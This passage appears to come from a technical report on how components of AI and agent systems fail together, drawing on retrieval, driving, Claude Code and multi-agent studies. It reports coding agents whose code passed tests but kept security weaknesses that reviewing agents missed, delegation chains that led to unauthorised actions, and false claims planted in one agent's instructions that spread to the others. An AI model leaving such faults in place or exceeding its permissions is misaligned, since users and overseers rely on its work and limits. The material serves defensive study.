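The last term is B's success rate on the correct outputs that A actually sends. An isolated test measures B's success rate on inputs that an engineer chose, and the two rates can be quite different. For example, the retailer's generator might answer 95% of questions correctly from hand-picked passages. In use, one set of passages in five also includes a policy from the wrong year, and on those sets the generator is right only 70% of the time. Its real success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If all ten components in the chain lost five points this way, the chain's success rate would fall from 60% to 35%.

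Retrieval systems have this problem, and better retrievers can make part of it worse. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models an irrelevant passage and told them to decline if it did not contain the answer. They measured how distracting the passage was by how likely the model was to answer anyway. Irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers were more distracting than those from weaker ones. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list even more distracting, probably because a passage that two ranking models wrongly rank highly also tends to mislead the generator. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found the same pattern in more advanced retrieval pipelines.

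These passages do harm even when the right passage is also present. Adding a highly distracting one lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 points. One of them, Falcon-3-3B, was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". Given the right passage and a harmless irrelevant one, it correctly answered *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the second passage instead described a popular misconception that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model gave that title. According to *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025), a model can even answer wrongly when given several passages together, though each passage alone would have led it to the right answer.

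A test that counts how often the right passage is in the top five would measure only the reranker's benefit. That benefit may well outweigh the harm, and newer models may be harder to distract than the fairly old ones in this experiment. But engineers can only find out whether a new retriever improves the answers by running it with their own generator.

### Mismatched assumptions

Components can also fail together because their developers made incompatible assumptions. The clearest case in Paul and Nandy's collection is the search system that gave fluent answers from irrelevant passages for nine days. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index and silently switched the embedding model from text-embedding-ada-002 to text-embedding-3-small. The query encoder, which turns each question into a list of numbers, kept using the old model.

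Each embedding model represents meaning as numbers in its own way, so comparing outputs from two different models doesn't show how similar the texts are. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so the comparison raised no error, even though average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41.

Each part could have passed its own tests. The indexing job had given every document a valid list of numbers, the query encoder had not changed, and the language model could still answer from good passages. Paul and Nandy note that each component's health checks measured only its own speed, error rate and uptime. The fault was in the relationship between the documents' numbers and the questions' numbers, which none of those checks measured.

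A smaller mismatch can be almost as harmful. In the eleven-day failure that Paul and Nandy describe, an index rebuild changed how the system scaled its embeddings. Its F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of its answers, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Outdated or mismatched indexes caused 10.7% of the incidents they collected.

Language models can use different names and formats in the same way. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a system in which language models design optical chips in several stages. Using different models for different stages improved only the first stage, extracting the required parts from a description. The next stage, choosing components, did worse than in any single-model workflow, and the overall success rate did not rise. In several trials, the second model could not match the first model's output to the template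 it had to fill in. The paper suggests that differences in terms and naming can also make a design wrong without causing an explicit error.

### Components adapted to each other's errors

Even correcting a real error can make a system worse if another component was tuned to compensate for it. Suppose a fault in the retailer's retriever makes every similarity score 0.1 too low. Engineers find by trial and error that the system works best when it discards passages that score below 0.5. If someone later corrects the scores, they all rise by 0.1, and the threshold lets through weak passages that it used to discard, which makes the answers worse.

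Sculley, Holt and colleagues summarised this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They worked at Google, where many learned models used one another's outputs. A model trained on a badly calibrated signal will probably learn to compensate, so correcting the signal can make the model's predictions worse. Engineers may also train a small model to correct the output of a larger one, then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one model harms the whole system.

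They argue from experience and do not measure the effect. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested it on a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for objects and activities in the image. A language model, which could not see the image, turned the words into possible captions, and a reranker chose the best one. Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct one component's output at a time, fed the corrections back into the system, and had people judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

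| Output that people corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

In one image, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. On average, though, corrections helped. The only decline from the original system, 0.7 points for activities, is small enough to be chance. The experiment is better evidence that engineers can misjudge which component to improve. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the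 reranker helped more.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found a clearer decline in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the system calculates its distance from this difference, called the disparity:

distance = *C* / disparity

*C* is a constant that depends on the cameras. If *C* is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means the object is 10 metres away, and a one-pixel error changes the distance by about 26 centimetres. At a disparity of 8 pixels, the object is 50 metres away, and the same error can change the distance by 7 metres.

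Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity model in a car-detection system with one whose average error was lower, 1.21 pixels instead of 1.28. The new model was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most cars in the test were fairly far away. Even after they retrained the car detector to use the new model, the detector's average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8. With perfect disparities it would have been 68.1, so the detector could benefit from better data. The disparity model's own test gave too little weight to the errors that most affected the detector.

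The pedestrian detector had a different problem. The precision of one version fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the new disparity model, even though Wu and colleagues tested the detector only on people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. They attributed the drop to training on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby people, the new model raised its precision from 30.5 to 34.2.

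More recent AI systems have similar problems. *Optimas* (2025) notes that well-optimised components may still work poorly together, because an earlier component has no information about which inputs help a later one. For each component, it therefore trains a scoring function that estimates the component's effect on the final result. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that improves itself in rounds. After one round accepted seven changes, each safe by itself, the balance between the detector's two kinds of error reversed. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, and it did not recover in the next ten rounds.

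*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require several facts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model, although Liu ran the larger model only once. An engineer who tested reflection on one model could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

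Liu's results also give some support to testing components separately. A formula that added a fixed amount for each component explained 91.6% of the variation in the small model's scores, although much of that variation came from whether the model had any tools. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study, the combinations Liu tried scored almost the same. Interference between these components may therefore matter less as models improve, but the same cannot be assumed for mismatched indexes or outdated thresholds, which do not depend on the language model's ability.

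### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code shows how hard it is to find these faults in a working product. The bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning was one of three changes that lowered the quality of Claude's work that spring. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

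| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Users complained |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | Users complained, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause |
| Limits on the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% in one evaluation | Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations |

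Anthropic chose the lower reasoning effort because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, but the tests could not show whether users would care more about speed or capability. Users preferred the more capable setting, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

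The deletion bug came from the way components interacted. Claude Code, the program on the user's computer, manages the conversation and sends it to Anthropic's programming interface (API), which passes it to the model. After an idle hour, Claude Code kept sending the API requests to drop old reasoning when it should have sent only one. The API carried out each request correctly, and the model worked with whatever reasoning remained. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, these requests removed even the reasoning behind the current step.

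The bug got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a state most tests probably never reached. An unrelated internal experiment with queued messages made it hard to reproduce, as did the display change that hid it in most command-line sessions.

Some users also reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. This seemed unrelated, but Anthropic thinks the same bug caused it. Anthropic's servers reuse earlier work on the part of a conversation that has not changed. Each time the bug deleted reasoning, it changed the conversation, so the servers had to process more of it again. A monitor that tracked reused work in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug earlier than any measure of answer quality.

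The limit on message length was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. But the instruction lowered coding quality when combined with other changes to the prompt, and the original evaluations did not detect this. A three-point drop is also easy to miss with a small set of test cases.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it could read all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewer who sees only one component's code may lack the information needed to find a fault between components, though the evidence is a single bug that the engineers already knew about.

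Outside users found useful evidence by examining complete sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing first. The postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the pattern fits a model that reasons less and loses information about why it started a task.

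Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change, and gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable. Gradual release may be the most useful of these measures for catching faults between components, because engineers do not have to predict which combination will fail.

### Whether component tests predict system failures

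Research on self-driving cars offers the most direct comparisons between component tests and system tests. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes offline testing, which runs a model on recorded data, from online testing, in which the model controls a vehicle and its decisions affect its next inputs. In experiments with steering models, large offline errors always led to serious safety violations online, but online tests found many violations that offline tests had missed.

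Feedback explains much of the difference. Suppose a steering error moves a car 2 centimetres to the left every tenth of a second. An offline test uses images recorded while a person kept the car in its lane, so the model makes the same small error on each image. On the road, the errors add up to a metre in five seconds unless the model corrects them, and the camera soon produces images unlike the recorded ones.

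In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) repeated the comparison with a real Volkswagen. They disturbed its sensor data in 72 ways, such as adding artificial rain or glare, or removing points. They did this first in recordings and then live as the car drove along a public street. Some camera disturbances that caused only small errors in the recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others that looked serious in the recordings had little effect on the road.

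The car's other driving system used laser scans and separate components for perception, planning and control. The disturbances harmed its perception more consistently, but the amount of harm poorly predicted whether the car would drive badly. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested one car on a 450-metre street, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

A component can also improve on its own tests in ways that the rest of the system cannot use. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected two planners, which choose a car's path, to several models that predict other vehicles' movements. In simulation, the more accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving. Some versions with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the originals or better.

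This is partly because standard benchmarks test a single prediction in each scene, but a car needs a new one many times a second. A predictor whose forecast keeps switching between another car turning and not turning could make the planner brake and accelerate repeatedly, even if its average error is low. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the experiment may have missed other interactions.

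Measuring each stage of an agent pipeline shows where tasks fail. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) found that GPT-4o chose the right first plan for 70.2% of web tasks but completed only 48.8%, so the later stages succeeded on only about 70% of the tasks with a correct plan. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the same calculation works for any pipeline that records each stage's result.

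Model benchmarks also leave out the software that carries messages to the model and, as Pandey and Singh observe, assume it delivers every prompt intact. In their case of overwritten conversation histories, the model answered correctly from the incomplete history it received, so testing the model again could not have revealed the fault.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that a system is correct without testing every combination of its components. The method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, links the components' contracts. Let A₁ and G₁ be the assumption and guarantee of one component, and A₂ and G₂ those of the next. The proof needs three facts:

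- The first component keeps its contract: A₁ ⇒ G₁.
- Its guarantee is strong enough for the next component: G₁ ⇒ A₂.
- The second component keeps its contract: A₂ ⇒ G₂.

Together these give A₁ ⇒ G₂, so the whole chain is correct whenever its input is valid. The argument extends to a chain of any length.

Suppose the retailer's sales tool guarantees a complete list of sales in dollars for any valid shop and dates. An ordinary program adds up the amounts, assuming the list is complete and uses one currency. The tool's guarantee satisfies both assumptions, so the total is correct. Engineers can later replace the sales tool without rechecking the adding program, as long as the new tool provides the same guarantee.

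Many agents work in a loop where a model calls a tool and the tool's reply affects the next call. A proof that the two work together would be circular if each component's guarantee depended on the other's at the same step. Engineers avoid this by proving that if all the guarantees held up to one step, they also hold at the next.

The method fails when the next component is the generator. The retriever can guarantee that it returns the five passages with the highest similarity scores. To answer well, the generator needs passages that contain the answer and do not mislead it. The experiments with distracting passages show that the retriever's guarantee does not ensure this. Engineers also cannot write the generator's assumption in a form that a program could check, because nobody can describe exactly which passages will mislead a particular model.

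The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces this difficulty to developers specifying learned components with training examples instead of the written specifications they use for conventional components. Because the examples can never cover every possible input, the specification is always incomplete. The report also finds that some assumptions behind a learned component's validity, such as whether the training data vary in all the important ways, cannot be checked before deployment.

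Engineers can partly get around this by using failure rates instead of absolute guarantees. Suppose the retriever returns unsuitable passages for at most 5% of questions, and the generator answers wrongly for at most 5% of the questions where the passages are suitable. Together they fail on at most 10% of questions, whether or not their failures are independent. But this limit holds only if both rates are correct for the questions employees actually ask and the passages the retriever sends, which isolated tests cannot establish.

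A proof can also succeed while the answer is wrong if nobody wrote down an important requirement. Suppose an employee at a retailer whose financial year begins in February asks for revenue "last quarter", meaning February to April. The language model queries the sales tool for January to March, the tool returns every sale in that period, and the adding program adds them correctly. Each component satisfies its contract, but the total covers the wrong months.

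The best response is usually to give the learned component less to guarantee. If ordinary code chooses the dates for "last quarter" and adds up the sales, engineers can apply assume-guarantee reasoning to the calculation. The language model then only has to recognise the request and put the result into words, and a program can check that the answer contains the right total. The model has to do more of the work on questions about written policies, so engineers need to test the components together for those.

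### What integration and end-to-end tests add

An integration test connects two or more real components and uses stand-ins for the rest. An end-to-end test runs the whole system, from the user's question to the final result. These tests cover the relationships between components that isolated tests leave out. For example, after every index rebuild, engineers could run 50 questions with known answers through the live query encoder and the new index. This would probably have revealed the mismatched embedding models within minutes.

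An integration test can also show which component caused a loss. Suppose engineers reuse the retriever's 200 test questions, each with its marked passage. The retriever finds that passage for 190 of them. When engineers give the generator only the right passage, it also answers 190 correctly. Multiplying the two rates predicts about 180 right answers from the combined system, but the real combination produces 168. Engineers can then take the 32 failures and correct the retriever's output by hand, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioning system:

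| Result | Questions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage was missing | 10 | The retriever |
| The right passage was present, and the generator succeeds when given it alone | 12 | Distracting passages |
| The right passage was present, and the generator fails even when given it alone | 10 | The generator |

The 12 failures in the middle row do not appear in either component's own tests. Engineers could reduce them by returning fewer passages or by training the generator to ignore distracting ones, then run the combined test again.

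End-to-end tests can find problems that no component's specification mentions. A test using the question about last quarter would fail if the system used the wrong months. For Claude Code, a test could resume a session after a simulated idle hour, continue for several turns, and check that the model still had its recent reasoning. Anthropic's experience shows that end-to-end tests find such problems only if they reach the state in which the components fail.

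Late steps are especially hard to test this way. In the chain of ten components, only about 63 of every 100 runs reach the last one without an earlier failure, so the last component gets much less testing than the first. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gives an example from agents that carry out security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing information it had found earlier because most of its failed runs ended before there was anything to reuse. Engineers can avoid mistaking early failures for late ones by recording how far each run gets, and by starting some tests from a saved state just before the late step.

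End-to-end tests can also be slow. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that an agent can take hours to finish one task and that the final score does not show what to fix. It recommends testing components both alone and in combination. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) likewise recommends end-to-end tests to check overall quality and component tests to decide what to improve. A sensible division is to run component tests after every change, integration tests for each boundary the change affects, and a smaller set of end-to-end tests before release.

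A complete run can still pass with a serious fault if the test does not check for it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems that write and repair code, all using GPT-4o-mini, and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional tests but had a security weakness. In one example, an agent had to repair a program that let users run harmful commands. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The program passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

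Some of the systems had a separate agent to review the code, but it did not stop the confirmed failures. A reviewing agent therefore cannot replace a test that tries to cause the failure. For the command program, such a test would send a harmful command and check that the program does not run it. The sample contains only faults that survived review, so it does not show how often such reviewers succeed.

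## Shared causes and cascading failures

The agents that reviewed that faulty code used the same model as the agents that wrote it, so they may well have had the same blind spots. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. In a cascade, one component's failure spreads to others. Either can make a system fail even when it seems to have plenty of checks and backup components.

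### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². The correlation *r* measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always miss the same faults. The general formula is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

For checkers that each miss 10% of faults, it gives these results:

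| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

An independent second checker catches 90% of the faults that the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 45%.

Adding more checkers may catch almost no additional faults. For example, checkers' misses could have a correlation of 0.5 because no checker can detect 5.3% of faults and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Two checkers together would then miss 5.5% of all faults, and either three or a hundred would miss 5.3%.

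Adding a crude check can therefore catch more faults than adding a second copy of a good one. If the retailer runs two copies of a checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.9, together they miss 9.1% of faults. Replacing the second copy with a check that misses 40% of faults, but for unrelated reasons, lowers that to 4%. The row count in the sales tool's contract is a useful check because it does not depend on a language model's judgement.

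### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate programmers write several versions of the same program. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 programs written independently at two universities from one specification. Each program was very reliable over a million test cases, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

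Copies of a language model have much more in common than those programs did. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together when one hands its work to the other. They ran 18,000 tasks and scored them with fixed rules instead of another model. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. If two checkers each missed 10% of faults and their misses were that correlated, both would miss 9.2% of faults, so the second would catch only about one in 13 of the faults the first missed.

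Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, because an agent that receives bad work is likely to fail too. The association fell significantly when the researchers gave the second agent a different model, which is better evidence for shared blind spots. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference. The experiment also included a pair of agents that used the same model in every condition. Their association did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the conditions explains the drop.

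Different methods can also fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, in which three agents used conventional machine learning to detect network intrusions and predict hospital readmissions. The agents used different kinds of model, but they erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Some cases are probably hard for any method that learns from the same data.

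The correlation can also mislead when checkers have different error rates. Suppose one checker misses 10% of faults and another misses 1%, all of which the first also misses. The weaker checker then adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.30, the highest value these error rates allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this limit can reverse the apparent order of two conditions. Engineers should therefore report both the correlation and how often the two checkers miss the same fault.

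Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence. Engineers could instead assume the worst case, but that often guarantees nothing. For example, if four components must all work and each fails 25% of the time, every run could fail, because the failures might never coincide. Engineers could also fit a standard statistical model of how failures coincide, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that more data can make this approach worse if the model is wrong, because it narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer.

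Their own method measures how often components succeed together and calculates the lowest system reliability consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error. On data from a four-stage pipeline, measuring 14 combinations instead of 10 raised the guaranteed reliability from 24.6% to 41.2%. This guarantee is still weak, but it does not depend on an assumption contradicted by the data.

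### How one false claim spreads between agents

Agents can make the same mistake separately, or they can copy it from one another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model copying in much the same way as the spread of an infection. Suppose an agent reads messages from *k* agents that have accepted a false claim, and each has a chance *β* of passing it on in one round. The chance that the agent accepts it is

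1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

In a group where every agent could read every other agent's messages, the best fit for *β*, the chance that one convinced neighbour passes the claim on, was 0.37. Three convinced neighbours would have a 75% chance of passing it on. The estimated chance that an agent drops a claim it has accepted was at most 2.5% per round in every layout, so agents rarely corrected themselves.

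To measure the spread, the researchers planted one false claim in the instructions of the first agent, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tried this in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems:

| Layout | Frameworks | How the claim spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain, MetaGPT | From one agent to the next |
| Star, with a central manager | LangGraph, CrewAI | To all the workers at once, after the manager accepted it |
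| Mesh, in which agents broadcast to one another | AutoGen, CAMEL | To nearly everyone within three steps |

In five of the six frameworks, the claim eventually reached every agent, even in some systems that had a reviewer. In the star layouts, a claim planted in LangGraph's central agent reached all the agents, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of them. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A central agent can therefore stop a worker's error from spreading, but its own errors reach every other agent.

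This experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in at most 12% of tasks in all but one setting, where it corrupted 47%. False claims presented as company policy corrupted 85% to 100% of results in every framework except CrewAI. A claim's apparent authority seems to matter more than its mere presence, which is worrying for silent tool failures because agents often treat a tool's reply as authoritative.

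Their defence is a program that sits between the agents and traces where each claim came from. It works as follows:

1. It splits each message into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on those that the record supports and blocks those that the record contradicts.
3. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain. The cheapest mode forwards them with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. A balanced mode checks uncertain claims from influential agents against outside evidence, and a strict mode checks them all.
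4. It returns blocked claims to the sender with the contrary evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest of the work continue.

The researchers compared this with three other defences in three of the frameworks. The number of tokens indicates the cost.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result |
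|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Tracing, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracing, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Tracing, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| A filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| A guard on which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The message filter and the guard blocked many false claims but usually stopped the work too. Tracing did better because it could remove one claim and keep the rest of the message.

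A further test shows that detecting a false claim helps little if nothing acts on the warning. With no defence, 2.2% of results were free of the false claim. When the tracing program detected false claims but could not block them or send them back, 3.1% were free of it, and the system used nearly five times as many tokens.

Tracing would probably work less well outside the experiment. The researchers checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, and a real system will often have no such evidence. The tracing program also introduces a shared cause of failure, because if it wrongly confirms a claim, every agent receives that claim as trusted information.

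### What another agent can add

A chain of agents can also fail because each one leaves out something the next one needs. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a limit for networks of agents whose messages never loop back. However the agents divide the work, they cannot do better on average than an ideal decision maker who has everything the network receives from outside, such as the question, documents and tool results.

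The proof starts from the fact that all of the network's information about the right answer comes from the outside material. A single decision maker with the same material could therefore imitate every agent in turn, including any random choices, and do exactly as well. It could also use a better method if one existed.

The researchers also derive how much a chain loses. Let *Y* be the right answer, *M*₀ the original material, and *M*₁ to *M*_*L* the messages that the agents pass on. If the system reports probabilities and a standard logarithmic rule scores them, the expected loss from passing messages is

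I(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + I(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + I(*Y*; *M*_{*L*−1} | *M*_*L*)

Each term is the amount of information about the right answer lost from one message to the next. No term can be negative, so an agent that sees only the latest message cannot recover what an earlier agent dropped.

One test used GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, on 200 multiple-choice questions. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly, while relays of two, three and five agents got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, the last slightly worse than guessing. The test was extreme because only the first agent saw the question, and it was told to analyse the question without answering it. Most real systems can avoid much of this loss by giving every agent the original request.

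In another version, the agents passed on a probability for each answer instead of prose. On 50 questions, a three-agent relay scored 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. The first agent also had to estimate the answer in this version, so the format was not the only difference. The result still suggests that agents should pass on the facts needed for the decision in a fixed form instead of relying on the next agent to find them in a summary.

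New information can greatly improve a model's accuracy. On questions about 200 fictional entities, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when the model could look them up. On ordinary questions, accuracy was already 90.7% and access to Wikipedia did not improve it, presumably because the model already knew most of what it found there.

The theorem compares a network with an ideal decision maker, and no real model is ideal. A second agent may catch a mistake in the first one's reasoning, and a model may handle several short tasks better than one long task. But a reviewer reading the same passages as the retailer's generator has no new evidence about the sales file. It would gain some by getting the row count from the file's header.

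Handoffs can lose both facts and limits on what an agent may do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some centralised systems, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. They recommend checking every important action against the original permission instead of an earlier agent's summary of it.

### Circuit breakers and separate resource pools

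Paul and Nandy found that a failure grew as it passed from one component to others in 34% of the incidents they studied. In eight of ten incidents involving timeouts, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes.

A circuit breaker stops other components from waiting for a tool that is unlikely to answer. With the settings that Paul and Nandy used, a breaker for the retailer's sales tool would work like this:

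1. In normal operation, the breaker passes calls to the tool and counts failures.
2. After five failures in 30 seconds, it "opens" and stops passing on calls. Each caller immediately receives a structured reply that the tool is unavailable.
3. It stays open for 30 seconds, which gives the tool time to recover.
4. In the usual design, it then lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal operation resumes. If the call fails, the breaker opens again.

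In Paul and Nandy's six-component testbed, a failure reached an average of 3.8 components without circuit breakers and 0.4 with them. The circuit breakers added less than two milliseconds per call in normal operation.

Before a breaker opens, a slow tool can still use up resources that other components need. Suppose the coordinating program can handle 100 requests at once, and ten sales questions arrive every second. If the sales tool hangs and each request waits 30 seconds, sales questions fill all 100 slots within about ten seconds, and employees who ask about the refund policy get no answer either.

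Separate resource pools prevent this by giving each component its own share of memory, connections and permitted calls. If sales questions can occupy only 20 places, the other 80 remain free for everything else. In Paul and Nandy's tests, separate pools reduced the share of requests that a fault affected from 78% to 28%. They also increased peak memory use by 18%, because one component could no longer borrow another's unused share. Wu's evening digest failed after daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's quota. Reserving part of that quota for the digest would probably have prevented the failure.

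An AI system also needs a breaker that tracks quality as well as error codes. During the nine-day failure from mismatched embedding models, the retriever kept reporting success, so a breaker that counted only errors would never have opened. One that also tracked the relevance of the retrieved passages could have opened within minutes.

A breaker that responds to quality checks needs a more carefully set threshold, because those checks raise false alarms. Suppose a system gives ten answers a second and its quality gate wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The gate would flag about six good answers every 30 seconds, so a breaker that opens after five flags would open in about 70% of those periods even if nothing was wrong. A threshold based on the share of flagged answers works better. If the breaker opened only when the gate flagged more than 10% of the last 300 answers, false alarms alone would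 almost never open it.

Paul and Nandy also report that systems with at least three of their protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with basic monitoring alone. They concede that basic monitoring alone is too weak a baseline, because many teams already retry failed calls with increasing delays.

### When error reports cause more failures

A component can report an error correctly and still start a cascade if its callers respond badly. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* discusses systems that stay overloaded after the original fault is gone. Retries are a common cause of this persistent overload.

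Suppose the sales tool can answer 100 calls a second and normally receives 80. A brief network fault makes every call fail, and each caller tries three times, so the load rises to 240 calls a second. When the network recovers, the tool starts on a long queue of old calls. By the time it answers each one, the caller has stopped waiting and sent another. These retries keep the tool fully busy with calls it answers too late. The overload can last until someone stops the retries or clears the queue.

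Retries also multiply when several layers make them. If three programs call one another in sequence and each makes up to three attempts, one request can produce 27 calls to the last component. If an agent also makes the whole request three times, the total can reach 81.

Some errors never go away on their own. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a tool returned malformed data, and the system repeated the call all weekend, which cost $2,400. The retry code did not increase the delay between attempts, and its list of errors not to retry omitted this one.

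The tool can return an error that shows whether the same call might succeed later. The caller can then retry only temporary failures, wait longer after each attempt, and add a random delay so that callers do not all retry at once. Engineers can also let only one layer retry and cap the total number of retries. If retries can add at most 10% to the normal load, the sales tool never receives more than 88 calls a second, which it can handle.

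As Brooker points out, adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that looks only at that number may keep adding them and make a large outage more likely. Brooker is also wary of systems that change their behaviour under overload, because engineers find them harder to understand. A circuit breaker is one such system, so engineers should deliberately open it in tests and check that callers can handle its reply.

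### Do layers of AI safety measures fail together?

AI developers often argue for "defence in depth", using several safety measures so that if one fails, another can still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten measures fail at once in only one of every ten billion cases. If the measures always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

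Even a modest common cause of failure removes most of the benefit of using several measures. If all the measures fail on the same 5.3% of dangerous cases, as in the earlier example with checkers, a system with ten measures still fails on about 5.3% of those cases. A single measure with a 1% failure rate would be safer.

To judge how much real measures overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with people's intentions. These include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from a second AI model, and having two models debate in front of a human judge. They then considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires.

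They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. This is a theoretical judgement about which conditions could affect each technique, not a measurement of how often techniques fail together. But some shared causes are easy to see. For example, a company under pressure from competitors might drop several costly measures at once, however much they differ technically.

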